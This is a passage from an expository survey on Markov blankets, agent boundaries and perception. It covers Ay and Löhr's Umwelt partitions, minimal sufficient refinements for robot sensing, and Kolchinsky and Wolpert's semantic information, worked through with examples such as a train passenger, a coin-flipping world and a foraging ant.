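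In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) has since tested the single-moment condition in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, in which spots form, grow, divide, compete and die. Across 96,315 observations of spots, the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with its average concentration in a ring just outside. If the flow of the chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, conditioning on that flow would bring this figure close to zero, but it rose to 0.130 nats.

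Pearson explains that the rise occurs because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and anyone who knows that difference can use one side to estimate the other. The push-button lamp from the first examples behaves the same way. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge worked better than conditioning on the flow, but it lowered the shared information by only about a fifth.

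A thicker boundary did separate the two sides. Pearson conditioned on a summary of the band around each spot and measured how much information the core still shared with the region beyond. They shared 0.173 nats without conditioning, and at most 0.005 when the band was about as wide as the spot's radius. But when he placed disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, an even thinner band was enough to separate the two sides. Diffusion therefore produces a thick blanket anywhere in the medium, and finding one does not show that an organism is inside. The test used averages at a single moment, so it does not rule out a thin blanket that takes history into account.

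### Agents that move

In November 2023, the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski published an objection to defining boundaries as Markov blankets, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. In the example, a causal graph has a variable for every place and time, and a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees. Demski takes a Markov blanket to be a fixed set of variables in the graph. If the set encloses only the left-hand path, it misses the grasshopper whenever the grasshopper jumps right. If it encloses both paths, it includes places where there is no grasshopper.

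A blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps does not help. Once every value is known, no uncertainty remains and any set of variables is trivially a blanket. One could build a model with a single variable for the grasshopper wherever it goes, but the modeller would then have already identified the agent that the blanket was meant to identify.

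John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, replied that this applies only to what he called structural blankets, which cut a graph at particular nodes. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, including a complicated function of the whole physical state. One example is the temperature at the grasshopper's surface, which has a value wherever the grasshopper is, even though no fixed place in the graph always carries it. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is, but still thought agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets.

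Demski then withdrew the general claim. He added a note to his post saying he had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* records that he no longer endorses the argument.

Demski still had a narrower concern about causation. Critch needs P to carry influence inward and A to carry it outward. Arrows show this in a causal graph, but an arbitrary function of the world's state has no arrows. Independence alone does not restore them, because it is symmetric. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a second causal model with larger-scale variables and require that interventions on it match interventions on the physical details. Demski's question of how much causal structure this approach can recover remained open.

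Critch's definition already allows the more general kind of blanket, because each of his four parts is a function of the whole world state. But the viscera must still have a value in every state, which is the difficulty Biehl raised for gliders. Entity-sets avoid this difficulty, but their patterns need not have a boundary between inside and outside.

### A modelling tool or a physical boundary

A more detailed model of the house could include the wire between the vane and the lamp. The wire's state would then separate the lamp from everything outdoors, including the vane. The blanket would move from the roof into the wall, even though the house itself had not changed.

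Bruineberg and colleagues object that the literature on the free energy principle confuses a model with the system it describes. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are properties of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be actual boundaries between organisms and the world. One of their examples is Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles with short-range forces gather into a blob. Friston drew a graph of which particles affected which at the end of the run, and used it to argue that blankets form spontaneously and are relevant to the origin of life. Bruineberg and colleagues see this as moving from a formal tool to a claim about organisms.

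They argue that Pearl's concept is well founded but cannot by itself settle where an organism or a mind ends. Researchers who want it to settle such questions need further metaphysical premises, and the answers then come from those premises rather than from the mathematics.

The article, published in 2022, drew 35 commentaries. In one of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that it is dangerous to use a modelling tool to support claims about what exists. But they think a sharp division between the two interpretations overlooks a continuum between them. The wire example gives their reply some support. If someone cuts the wire, the lamp stops responding to the vane, whatever model we use. A blanket drawn at the wire therefore reflects a fact about the house, even though the choice between wire and vane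 depends on the model's level of detail.

The objection is strong against inferring an organism's one true boundary from a blanket. It is weaker against an account of perception that is explicitly relative to a boundary, because such an account allows both the vane and the wire and gives a partition for each. Critch's position is somewhere in between. He insists that his world state is the world in full detail, not a simplified model, but an observer still has to choose how to divide it.

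### Finding boundaries in data

If boundaries reflect something about the world, an algorithm should be able to find them without being told where they are. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents such an algorithm. At each point in time, it labels each small element of a system as part of an object, the object's boundary or the environment. An element cannot move from object to environment without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm also summarizes each part with a few variables and lets the object and the environment interact only through the boundary. It searches for the labels and variables that best explain the data, with a built-in preference for simple explanations.

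The preference for simplicity is essential because a blanket alone shows only one of many possible ways to divide a system in two. Beck and Ramstead point out that every element has a blanket at every moment, and that allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of candidates.

In simulations of burning fuses, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. The labels followed the flame along the fuse and disappeared when it went out. This counters the objection that Markov blankets cannot represent things whose material keeps changing, although in some runs the algorithm labelled the fuse less sensibly, for example by treating the burned part as the object.

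The algorithm found two common solutions for Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass momentum to one another. In one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on, and the boundary exists only briefly during collisions. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. A ball swinging on the far side is therefore the object in the first solution, but part of the environment that the object perceives in the second.

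In a simulated cell, the algorithm found five objects, including early and late forms of both the membrane and the nucleus. A biologist would probably count each pair as one structure that had changed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes many nested and partly overlapping blankets, associated with processes such as metabolism or sensing, instead of a single division of an organism. What the organism perceives would then depend on which process is being considered.

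*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) takes a simpler approach to simulated agents. Its program groups variables that share information and checks whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then classifies each group's variables as sensory, active or internal. The program tended to merge agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, because their groups were not independent enough to pass. This is a problem for a method of finding perceivers, since the more agents affect each other, the more likely it is to merge them.

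It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that respond to the sun in the same way. Passive observation gives no reason to separate them, but an experimenter could shade one panel and see that the others do not change. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) bases its measures on such interventions. The experimenter specifies the boundary in advance, makes randomly assigned changes on one side and compares the distributions of responses on the other. The same method would distinguish the copier from the timer.

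## A five-state world and what its observer can never tell apart

An agent with a fixed boundary may still learn far more over a lifetime than in one step. The snail's partition covered an hour or two, and the glider's covered a single step. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2018) set no time limit and let the agent try any sequence of actions. Two states of the world then count as the same for the agent only if no sequence of actions would make the probabilities of its sensor readings differ.

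Ay and Löhr wanted a mathematical version of Uexküll's Umwelt. Uexküll illustrated the idea with two pictures of a bee's surroundings, one as people see them and one showing only what the bee perceives. He also described a "function-circle", in which an animal's responses affect the outer world and so change the stimuli it receives next. Ay and Löhr model this circle as a perception-action loop with a separate sensor and actuator. When the world is in state w, the sensor reads s with probability p(s | w). The agent's controller uses a policy, which may be random, to select an action a, and the world then moves to a new state w′ with probability p(w′ | w, a).

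### Three partitions of one world

A train moves one station to the right at each step, from station 1 to station 5, and then stays there. A passenger in a windowless carriage hears a chime at station 5 and nothing at the other four. The passenger cannot influence the train, so the only action is to sit still. Ay and Löhr's definitions give three partitions of the stations.

The immediate partition groups two world states together if they give the same probabilities for the current sensor reading, so the passenger's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. If the controller keeps every reading, this is the sensor partition used for the snail. A controller that ignores some readings has a coarser sensor partition.

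The intrinsic partition takes all future readings into account. Two world states w and v are sensory equivalent, and belong to the same cell, if

P(s₁, s₂, s₃, … | w, a₁, a₂, …) = P(s₁, s₂, s₃, … | v, a₁, a₂, …)

for every sequence of readings and every sequence of actions. The agent carries out the whole sequence of actions regardless of what it senses along the way. For the passenger, the chime first sounds at the fifth reading if the train starts at station 1, at the fourth if it starts at station 2, and so on. All five stations therefore have their own cells. At station 1, nothing tells the passenger that the train is not at station 2. The difference appears only later, and only to a passenger who has counted the stops. Ay and Löhr define what the readings could reveal and leave open whether the agent has the memory to use it.

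The extrinsic partition also uses knowledge of how the world works. It starts from the immediate partition and splits any cell whose members differ, under some action, in their probability of moving into one of the current cells. This continues until no cell splits.

| Round | Cells | Reason for the latest split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} | The chime sounds only at 5 |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} | 4 leads to 5 |
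| 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 3 leads to 4 |
| 3 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 2 leads to 3 |

After three rounds, every station has its own cell. Each round adds at least one cell, so no five-state world can need more than three rounds once the sensor has made a first distinction. The final partition is closed under the dynamics, because the current cell and the action determine the probabilities of the next cell. Ay and Löhr prove that it is the coarsest closed partition that refines the immediate one. Any closed refinement has to make every split in the table. For example, a cell containing both 2 and 3 would not determine whether the train is about to reach 4.

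### Why the two views agree without randomness

The intrinsic and extrinsic partitions of the stations are the same. This holds in every deterministic world. The proof takes two steps.

1. If two states share an extrinsic cell, they give the same reading probabilities now, and every action takes both into one cell, where the same is true again. Their readings therefore agree for ever, and they share an intrinsic cell.
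2. If two states share an intrinsic cell, so do their successors under any action a, because the successors' readings are the original states' later readings when the action sequence begins with a. The intrinsic partition is therefore closed, and the extrinsic partition, as the coarsest closed refinement, cannot be finer.

The sensor may be noisy, since the argument compares probabilities of readings, but the world must be deterministic. In a random world, the first step still works if it uses the probabilities of moving into each cell, so the extrinsic partition is always at least as fine as the intrinsic one. The second step can fail because a state may have several possible successors, and two states with different successors can have the same probabilities of readings after averaging over those successors.

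### The coin-flipping world

Ay and Löhr give an example of such a world. It has five states, and the agent only observes.

| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each | 2 or 3, with probability ½ each |
| 2 | Always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, with probability ½ each | 5 |

Once the world is in state 4 or 5, it stays there, and every reading is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The first reading in state 1 is also a fair flip. The world then moves to state 2 or 3 with equal probability. One of these always gives 0 and the other always gives 1, so the second reading is a fair flip too. After that the world stays in state 4, so an observer who starts in state 1 also sees fair, independent coin flips for ever. The intrinsic cells are therefore {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}, the same as the immediate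 cells.

The extrinsic construction separates state 1 from states 4 and 5, because state 1 leads to the cell {2} with probability ½ and states 4 and 5 never lead there. The cells are then {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}, and no further splits occur. With the reading probabilities as labels, these are the classes of bisimilar states described for the snail.

If all five states are equally likely at the start, the extrinsic cell has an entropy of 1.92 bits and the intrinsic cell 1.37 bits. The observer cannot recover the 0.55-bit difference, however long it watches. A single run reveals only 0.4 bits about the starting state, all from the first reading, because later readings are fair coin flips whatever the starting state. An observer whose first reading is 0 should give state 2 a probability of 40 percent, and no later reading will change this. To find out that state 2 always gives 0, the observer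 would have to return to the same starting state many times. Sensory equivalence is defined by exact probabilities, so states can count as different even if a single run could never show which one was the starting state. The observer could not distinguish states 1, 4 and 5 even with unlimited repetition.

The example depends on an exact balance of probabilities. If state 1 led to state 2 with probability 0.51, state 1's second reading would be 0 slightly more often than 1, and the intrinsic partition would also separate state 1 from states 4 and 5.

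### A world model the observer can always adopt

The intrinsic partition of this world is not closed. If the world is in {1, 4, 5}, its chance of moving to state 2 is ½ or zero, depending on which of the three states it is in. An agent that used only the intrinsic cells might therefore seem to have an incoherent picture of the world, since those cells don't determine what happens next.

Ay and Löhr prove that the agent can always avoid this by assuming different dynamics. A suitable model gives the same readings as the real world for every sequence of actions, and the intrinsic partition is closed under it. In one such model, each intrinsic cell has a representative state, and every state in the cell moves as its representative does. The readings stay the same because each state is sensory equivalent to its representative. The first reading has the same probabilities for both, and every later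 step replaces a state with another that has the same probabilities for future readings.

In the coin-flipping world, state 4 can represent {1, 4, 5}. All three states then move to 4, so the model has a single coin-flipping condition that lasts forever. State 1 can represent the set equally well, but in that model the world alternates at every step between a state that flips a coin and one of two states with a fixed reading. Both models predict the observer's readings perfectly. Ay and Löhr accept that a model that is perfect in this sense may be wrong about whatever the agent cannot infer.

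The theorem's conditions matter only if there are infinitely many world states. The set of states has to be compact, which for a region of a line or plane means that it is bounded and includes its edges. For each action, the probabilities of readings and of next states also have to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the world's state changes them only a little. With infinitely many cells, a careless choice of representatives could leave some of the model's probabilities undefined, and these conditions make it possible to avoid that. Without compactness a model still exists, but it meets only a weaker technical requirement.

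Because a consistent model always exists under these conditions, Ay and Löhr take the intrinsic partition as the right definition of the Umwelt. The extrinsic partition includes distinctions that the agent can draw only if it already knows how the world works. Their choice fits the idea that an agent perceives only differences that affect it, since states 1 and 4 have the same effects on everything the observer will ever receive. The extrinsic partition is still better for an engineer who can see the whole system and wants to predict what the real world will do. The theorem shows only that a consistent model exists. Whether an actual agent forms one depends on its controller, which the proof does not consider.

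### Why infinite worlds need more than cells

Ay and Löhr state their definitions in terms of distinctions instead of cells. A distinction is a set of world states for which knowing the current cell is enough to tell whether the world is in the set. The train passenger's immediate partition gives four distinctions: no station, the first four stations, the fifth station, and all stations. In general, n cells give 2ⁿ distinctions, one for each subset of the cells. In a finite world, the cells and the distinctions determine each other, so one can start with either.

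In an infinite world, two agents can have the same cells but different distinctions. Suppose the world's state is a point chosen at random between 0 and 1. The first agent can find out whether the point lies in any given interval, and the second can find out only whether it is on a given list of points. The list may be infinite, provided its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both agents can separate any two points, so each agent's partition gives every point its own cell. But the second agent cannot tell whether the point is in the left half of the range. The answers it gets also carry no information, because a random point has zero probability of being on any such list. The first agent gains another bit each time it halves the range.

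One therefore has to specify the distinctions themselves, as a collection of sets that mathematicians call a sigma-algebra. It contains the empty set, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any numbered list of its members. In terms of questions, an agent that can answer "is it in A?" can also answer "is it outside A?", and an agent that can answer every question on a numbered list can also tell whether at least one answer is yes. In the spaces that Ay and Löhr consider, the cells again determine all the distinctions if some numbered list of basic questions generates them. They show that such a list exists for the extrinsic distinctions whenever the agent's possible actions can be numbered.

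These rules assume that the agent combines its answers, but Ay and Löhr warn that it may have no mechanism for doing so. If one sensor shows that the world is in A and another shows that it is in B, it follows logically that the world is in both, even if no part of the agent puts the two readings together. The smoke alarm and the gas alarm jointly separate three situations, but when the house is empty, nobody combines their signals.

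### What acting adds

Uexküll divided an animal's Umwelt into what it perceives (the perceptual world, or *Merkwelt*) and what it does (the effector world, or *Wirkwelt*). One could define a set of distinctions for each and then combine them. Ay and Löhr test this idea on two extreme agents.

A passive observer, such as the train passenger, senses but cannot act. The passenger's effector world is empty, so if the Umwelt contained only distinctions that belong to both worlds, the passenger's would be empty too, even though the passenger hears the chime. A garden sprinkler that runs on a timer and has no sensors is a blind actor. If the Umwelt contained every distinction that belongs to either world, the sprinkler's would include the difference between wet and dry soil, even though only someone else can notice it.

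The intrinsic definition gives the passenger five cells and the sprinkler only one, because the sprinkler has no readings for its actions to change. Actions therefore add distinctions only by affecting what the agent senses later. This is reasonable for an account of perception, but it is narrower than Uexküll's concept of the Umwelt, which includes everything an animal does.

If an agent both senses and acts, its available actions can change the partition even if its sensor stays the same. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) describes a corridor of five squares with a bad smell at both ends. One agent can step left or right, and another can turn around or go one square forward. Both agents smell the same thing on any given square, and both stay where they are if they step into a wall.

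For the agent that steps left or right, one round of refinement separates all five squares. At the left end, stepping left keeps the smell and stepping right removes it, and the reverse is true at the right end. The turning agent has ten states, because it can face either way on each square. Two rounds of refinement sort these into five classes, each containing a state and its mirror image, such as facing the wall at the left end and facing the wall at the right end. This agent can distinguish a wall ahead from a wall behind, but it can never tell one end of the corridor from the other. Weinstein and colleagues conclude that the two agents bring about different environments, although the corridor is physically the same.

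The intrinsic definition covers every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent never performs. Ay and Löhr also construct a set of distinctions for one particular policy, assuming the agent has no memory and acts only on its current reading. These distinctions don't depend on what an action would do in a state where the policy never selects it. For the turning agent, different policies give different sets of distinctions.

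| Policy | Classes |
|---|---|
| Always turn | At an end; elsewhere |
| Go forward if there is a smell, otherwise turn | At an end facing the wall; at an end facing away; elsewhere |
| Choose at random between turning and going forward | All five pairs of mirror images |

An agent that only turns on the spot never finds out how far it is from the smell, so a model of the corridor with the wrong distances would serve it just as well as a correct one. Ay and Löhr note that the agent can't detect such an error, whatever state the world starts in, but that the error can become important once the agent changes its policy. If the agent tries going forward even occasionally, two classes are no longer enough.

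### Sensors and refinements in robotics

Roboticists arrived at the same constructions while asking how little sensing a robot needs. *11.1.1 Sensors*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006), describes a sensor as a function from states of the world to readings. The readings partition the states, as the smoke alarm's readings did in the kitchen.

LaValle's *Sensor lattices* arranges all possible sensors for a given set of states in a hierarchy according to these partitions. A sensor with a finer partition can replace a coarser one because its reading determines what the coarser sensor's reading would have been. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) calls this simulation. If a state can produce several readings, the cells overlap and no longer form a partition. Ay and Löhr deal with this by comparing probabilities, while *Lattices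 of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) extends the hierarchy to covers, which are collections of sets that may overlap.

Weinstein and colleagues call a closed partition sufficient, and they call the coarsest closed partition that refines a given partition its minimal sufficient refinement. In a deterministic world, if the given partition is the sensor's, this refinement is the extrinsic partition and therefore also the intrinsic one. They prove that it exists and is unique for any starting partition and any number of states, because closed partitions can be merged. Merging two closed refinements puts two states together whenever either partition does, or whenever a chain of such pairs links them. The result is still closed and at least as coarse as both. Merging all the closed refinements this way gives the coarsest one.

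The coarsest closed refinement may not be unique if an action has no outcome in some state. Suppose the only action takes state 0 to 3 and state 2 to 4 but is impossible in state 1. If the starting cells are {0, 1, 2}, {3} and {4}, states 0 and 2 must be separated because they lead to different cells. State 1 can stay with either of them, so there are two equally coarse refinements. Weinstein and colleagues point out that when actions can lack outcomes, deciding whether a closed refinement with a given number of cells exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a generally fast method for it.

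They also tried to learn the refinement through interaction, with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse makes three choices between left and right, and some routes lead to cheese. The initial labels mark only whether the mouse has reached cheese. The program splits a label when the same action, taken under the same label, has led to two different labels. It merges labels again when enough experience shows that they behave alike. Over 20 runs, the program took an average of 364 steps to find the minimal sufficient refinement of the maze's 15 states.

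The mouse gets extra help when the program splits a label. The program randomly divides the underlying maze positions into two halves and gives them different labels from then on, which in effect gives the mouse a new sensor for a difference it could not detect before. Weinstein and colleagues have no proof that the method works in general, and they expect it may fail with many more actions.

### A copy of the world from a single click

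A robot that cannot acquire new sensors can still use its memory of what it has done. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) consider all the command sequences a robot could carry out from a fixed starting state, and label each with the sensor reading at its end. They then take the minimal sufficient refinement of these labels and treat each resulting class as one internal state.

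One example is a corridor with four positions, where the sensor shows green only at the left end. If the robot starts there, "right" and "right, right, left" both bring it to the second position. Any further commands will produce the same readings after either sequence, so the two sequences belong to the same class. The infinitely many possible sequences fall into four classes, and the moves between classes match the moves between positions, so the robot ends up with a copy of the corridor's structure without being given a map.

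The main theorem covers every deterministic world in which each state is reachable from every other. In such a world, the classes of command sequences have the same structure as the world's minimal sufficient refinement. If that refinement gives every world state its own cell, the robot's internal system is an exact copy of the world.

Even a very poor sensor can be enough to tell every state apart. Imagine a robot arm with three joints, each of which turns by one degree at a time. Its only sensor clicks in one particular position and in no other. If an obstacle blocks a movement, the arm stays where it is. Without obstacles there are 360³ positions, or about 47 million, and the robot can tell any two of them apart by moving and checking for the click. To see why, take two different positions and a series of commands that brings the arm from the first to the click. The same commands bring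 the arm from the second to a different position, where there is no click.

- The arm that started from the other position does not click at the end, which separates the two.
- Both arms click at the same moment. In that case they came together at some step, after being in different positions just before. A turn keeps different positions different unless an obstacle stops one of the arms, so one of them must have wasted a command by staying where it was. But the series was the shortest for both, so this cannot happen.

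The argument works only if every position can be reached from every other and no command takes two different states to the same third state. The arm meets the second condition because its movements are reversible except where an obstacle stops them.

Weinstein and colleagues relate the result to the free energy principle's idea of minimizing surprise. They call a coupling surpriseless if the robot's internal state always determines its sensor reading. A compact copy appears only when the robot also merges as many internal states as it can while keeping the coupling surpriseless. A robot that stored every command it had ever carried out would have a surpriseless coupling, because no two sequences of commands would lead to the same internal state, but it would not have a compact copy.

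The theorem shows what such a process would lead to, but not how a robot could carry it out. The arm has six commands, which give about 60 million sequences of ten commands, more than there are positions, and the construction uses sequences of every length. According to the paper, the calculation is not feasible in this form, the assumption of perfect prediction is unrealistic, and most applications do not need an exact copy.

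The coin-flipping world shows that determinism is also essential. Even an observer that processed its readings perfectly could not tell state 1 from state 4 there. In a random world, the agent can at best arrive at one of the consistent models that Ay and Löhr describe, and several models may fit equally well.

### The smallest sufficient robot brain

Many tasks do not require a copy of the world. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) looked for the weakest internal system that still lets a robot do its task. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*. They define the robot's "brain" as a set of internal states, a rule that updates the state after each sensor reading, and a policy that assigns an action to each state. The brain is minimal if reducing it further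 would make the task impossible. Its states correspond to classes of past readings and actions, rather than to classes of world states as in the partitions above.

An example that Weinstein and colleagues took from earlier work on filters shows how small such a brain can be. Three sensor beams, a, b and c, divide a ring-shaped area into three regions, and two bodies move around the ring. When a body crosses a beam, the observer learns which beam was crossed, but not which body crossed it or in which direction. The observer's task is to track whether the two bodies are in the same region.

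Four internal states are enough if the observer knows how the bodies start. One means the bodies are in the same region, and the others mean they are in neighbouring regions with beam a, b or c between them. If the bodies are together and something crosses beam a, they are now on either side of it. If something crosses beam a again, they are back together. If something crosses beam b instead, one body has moved into the next region and beam c is now between them. Merging any two of the four states would eventually lead to a wrong answer. The observer never needs to know where either body is, or even which region they share when they are together.

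Acting can require even fewer distinctions than keeping track. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, point out that a robot with a task only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. In the smelly corridor, the agent that steps left or right needs five classes to predict what it will smell next, but it can reach the right end by always stepping right, with no sensor and a single internal state. A system that predicts every reading correctly may therefore contain many distinctions that the task never uses. For a given plan, Sakcak and colleagues show that a minimal internal system exists and is unique under mild assumptions. They also work out which sensors are sufficient for a robot that has no memory and chooses each action from its current reading, and apply the theory to finding shortest paths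 in an area with straight walls.

*An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) later applied the same test to scene graphs, which are richer descriptions of a robot's surroundings as a network of objects and their relations. It uses refinements and merged states to study whether a scene graph keeps the distinctions that planning requires.

Ay and Löhr point out that when there are two agents, each one's outer world includes the other's sensor, controller and actuator, so the two outer worlds differ even if the agents share a room. The only distinctions both agents can make concern the world they have in common. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) considers how far two agents' representations have to agree before the agents can interact. The agents need to separate two configurations only if the difference can affect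 the interaction. An agreed representation that separates more is "task-over-refined". It may still work, but it requires more agreement than the interaction does.

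## A forager and the distinctions that matter for its survival

A robot's task determines which distinctions it can ignore, but someone has to set that task. A living thing needs to stay alive even if no one sets it a task. The sensor partition doesn't reflect this need, because it also includes distinctions that don't affect the agent's survival. The glider's viability constraint does concern survival, but it sorts surroundings only by whether the glider survives them.

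An imaginary ant leaves its nest each morning. Food lies to the left or the right, and the ant faces the side where the food is. The ant is wet if it is raining and dry otherwise. Rain affects the ant, so the sensor partition separates rainy mornings from dry ones. But this ant walks equally well wet or dry, and the weather does not affect whether it survives the day.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a test for distinguishing such cases. They call any correlation between a system and its environment "syntactic information", and the part that the system needs to keep existing "semantic information". To identify the semantic part, they destroy some of the correlation and check whether this changes how well the system survives.

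### Scrambling the ant's information

Suppose the food is equally likely to be on either side, and it rains on half of all mornings, whichever side the food is on. The ant walks the way it is facing. It survives the day with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.3 if it does not. The test has five steps.

1. Measure the correlation at the start. With X for the ant's state and Y for the environment's, I(X; Y) is 2 bits, one for the food side and one for the weather.
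2. Choose a coarse-graining, which is a function φ that assigns each environment state to a cell. One possibility is to sort the mornings by food side alone.
3. Scramble all the correlation that the coarse-graining does not keep, by setting p̂(x | y) = p(x | φ(y)). In effect, this shuffles the ants among the mornings within each cell. If the cells are the two food sides, an ant that faces left still gets a morning with food on the left, but a wet ant may get a dry morning.
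4. Let the ant and its environment run as usual for a fixed time, here one day.
5. Compare the system's viability with what it would have been without the scrambling. Viability is a number that measures how well the system persists, and for the ant it can be the probability of surviving the day.

Different coarse-grainings give different results.

| What the coarse-graining keeps | Information kept | Probability of survival |
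|---|---|---|
| Food side and weather | 2 bits | 0.9 |
| Weather, and food side only when it rains | 1.5 bits | 0.75 |
| Food side | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| Weather | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.6 |

The value of information is the actual viability minus the viability after complete scrambling, which is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The amount of semantic information is the least information that a coarse-graining can keep without changing viability. For the ant this is 1 bit, because some ants would go the wrong way if any cell contained both mornings with food on the left and mornings with food on the right. Semantic efficiency is semantic information divided by the total initial information, so it is ½. The partition that matters for this ant's survival has two cells, one for each food side.

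The second row of the table shows that the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how well an ant does. An ant with 1.5 bits does worse than one with a single bit about the food.

Information can also do harm. If the ant always walked away from the food, it would survive with probability 0.3, and complete scrambling would raise this to 0.6. The value of information would be −0.3, but the amount of semantic information would still be 1 bit. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* gives a similar example, in which two controllers have identical information profiles but opposite outcomes. It also proves that a successful controller needs some information if the challenges it faces are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other causal route to its output.

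Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the same reasoning to things that are not agents. Moving rocks from one field to another hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so the value of information is very low for a rock. It is also low for a hurricane over an hour, as long as its new surroundings also have a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere. A bird that has hidden food in a forest does much worse in a different forest, because its memory of the hiding places doesn't match the new forest.

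### Food in one of five places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent on a line of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and one unit of food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent moves towards a target, which initially matches the food's location. It eats as soon as it is within one location of the food. Without food, it starves after five steps.

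The agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food, but only 1.37 bits are semantic. Food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent does not need to distinguish these locations. The best coarse-graining has the cells {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, and the semantic efficiency is about 0.6.

Unlike the sensor partition, this partition does not come from an equivalence relation. Judged by survival alone, merging locations 1 and 2 would do no harm either, because an agent that heads for 2 can reach food at 1. Merging 2, 3 and 4 is also harmless, but merging all four would sometimes leave the agent at 3 or 4 when the food is at 1. Whether the agent can drop a distinction therefore depends on which others it keeps, so finding the partition that keeps the least information requires comparing whole partitions.

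There may be more than one such partition. Suppose an agent knows the locations of two equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one. The agent is harmed only if its information about both locations is scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these redundant sources of semantic information, and in such cases the definition gives no basis for choosing between the two partitions.

The ant and the agent on the line have all their information at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the information an agent gathers along the way with transfer entropy, the same quantity that gave the snail's intake of information per hour. For a single step, it is I(X′; Y | X). To scramble this information, they coarse-grain the environment's influence on the agent at every step and leave the agent's influence on the environment unchanged.

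### How accurately a forager has to aim

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves at constant speed across a square plain. Food items appear at random places and decay, with about a thousand present at a time. The forager can collect anything within a distance r and detect anything within a distance R, four times as long. It travels in a straight line until it detects an item, then turns towards it and keeps going until an item is within reach. Moving uses fuel, each item refills a tenth of the tank, and the forager dies when the tank is empty.

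Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor, so that it sets off at a random angle to the true direction of the food. At noise level η, all angles up to 180η degrees on either side are equally likely, and each detection transfers log₂(1/η) bits. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, and the forager started each simulation with half a tank of fuel.

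Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a critical level, and beyond it they fell sharply. The critical level follows from geometry. An item at the edge of the detection range is at distance R, and the forager passes within r of it as long as the angle of error is no larger than the one whose sine is r/R. With r/R = ¼ this angle is 14.5 degrees, which gives η = 0.080 and

log₂(1/0.080) = 3.64 bits per detection.

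Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. A perfect sensor would supply the infinitely many bits needed to specify an exact direction, but 3.64 bits are nearly as good. At 2 bits, the error in direction can reach 45 degrees, and the forager comes within reach of an item at the edge of its range only about a third of the time.

In this model, a full tank lasts 50 time steps. Foragers with enough information lived for about 750 steps on average, while the formula for a forager with a useless sensor gives about 42. An extra bit of information adds the most lifetime near the threshold. Far below it, the forager's aim is still too poor for another bit to help much, and far above it, the forager already reaches nearly everything it detects.

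The threshold depends only on the ratio r/R. If the forager could reach half as far as it can detect, it would need only 2.58 bits. The threshold was the same at six different speeds and under three other search strategies, such as wandering at random until food is in range. The curve also had the same shape for the mean lifetime as for the median.

Above the threshold, the forager's lifetime still increases slightly with more information, because a forager that aims slightly wrong reaches the food but travels a little further. Under the approximate bound that Sowinski and colleagues derive, this extra travel shortens its lifetime by about 4 percent at the threshold, and each further bit reduces the loss to roughly a quarter of its previous size. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same. Taken literally, it would count all the forager's directional information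 as semantic, because even the smallest error lengthens some journeys. The figure of 3.64 bits therefore depends on ignoring small losses, much as a workable partition of real probabilities has to ignore small differences.

### Planets, bacteria and drugs

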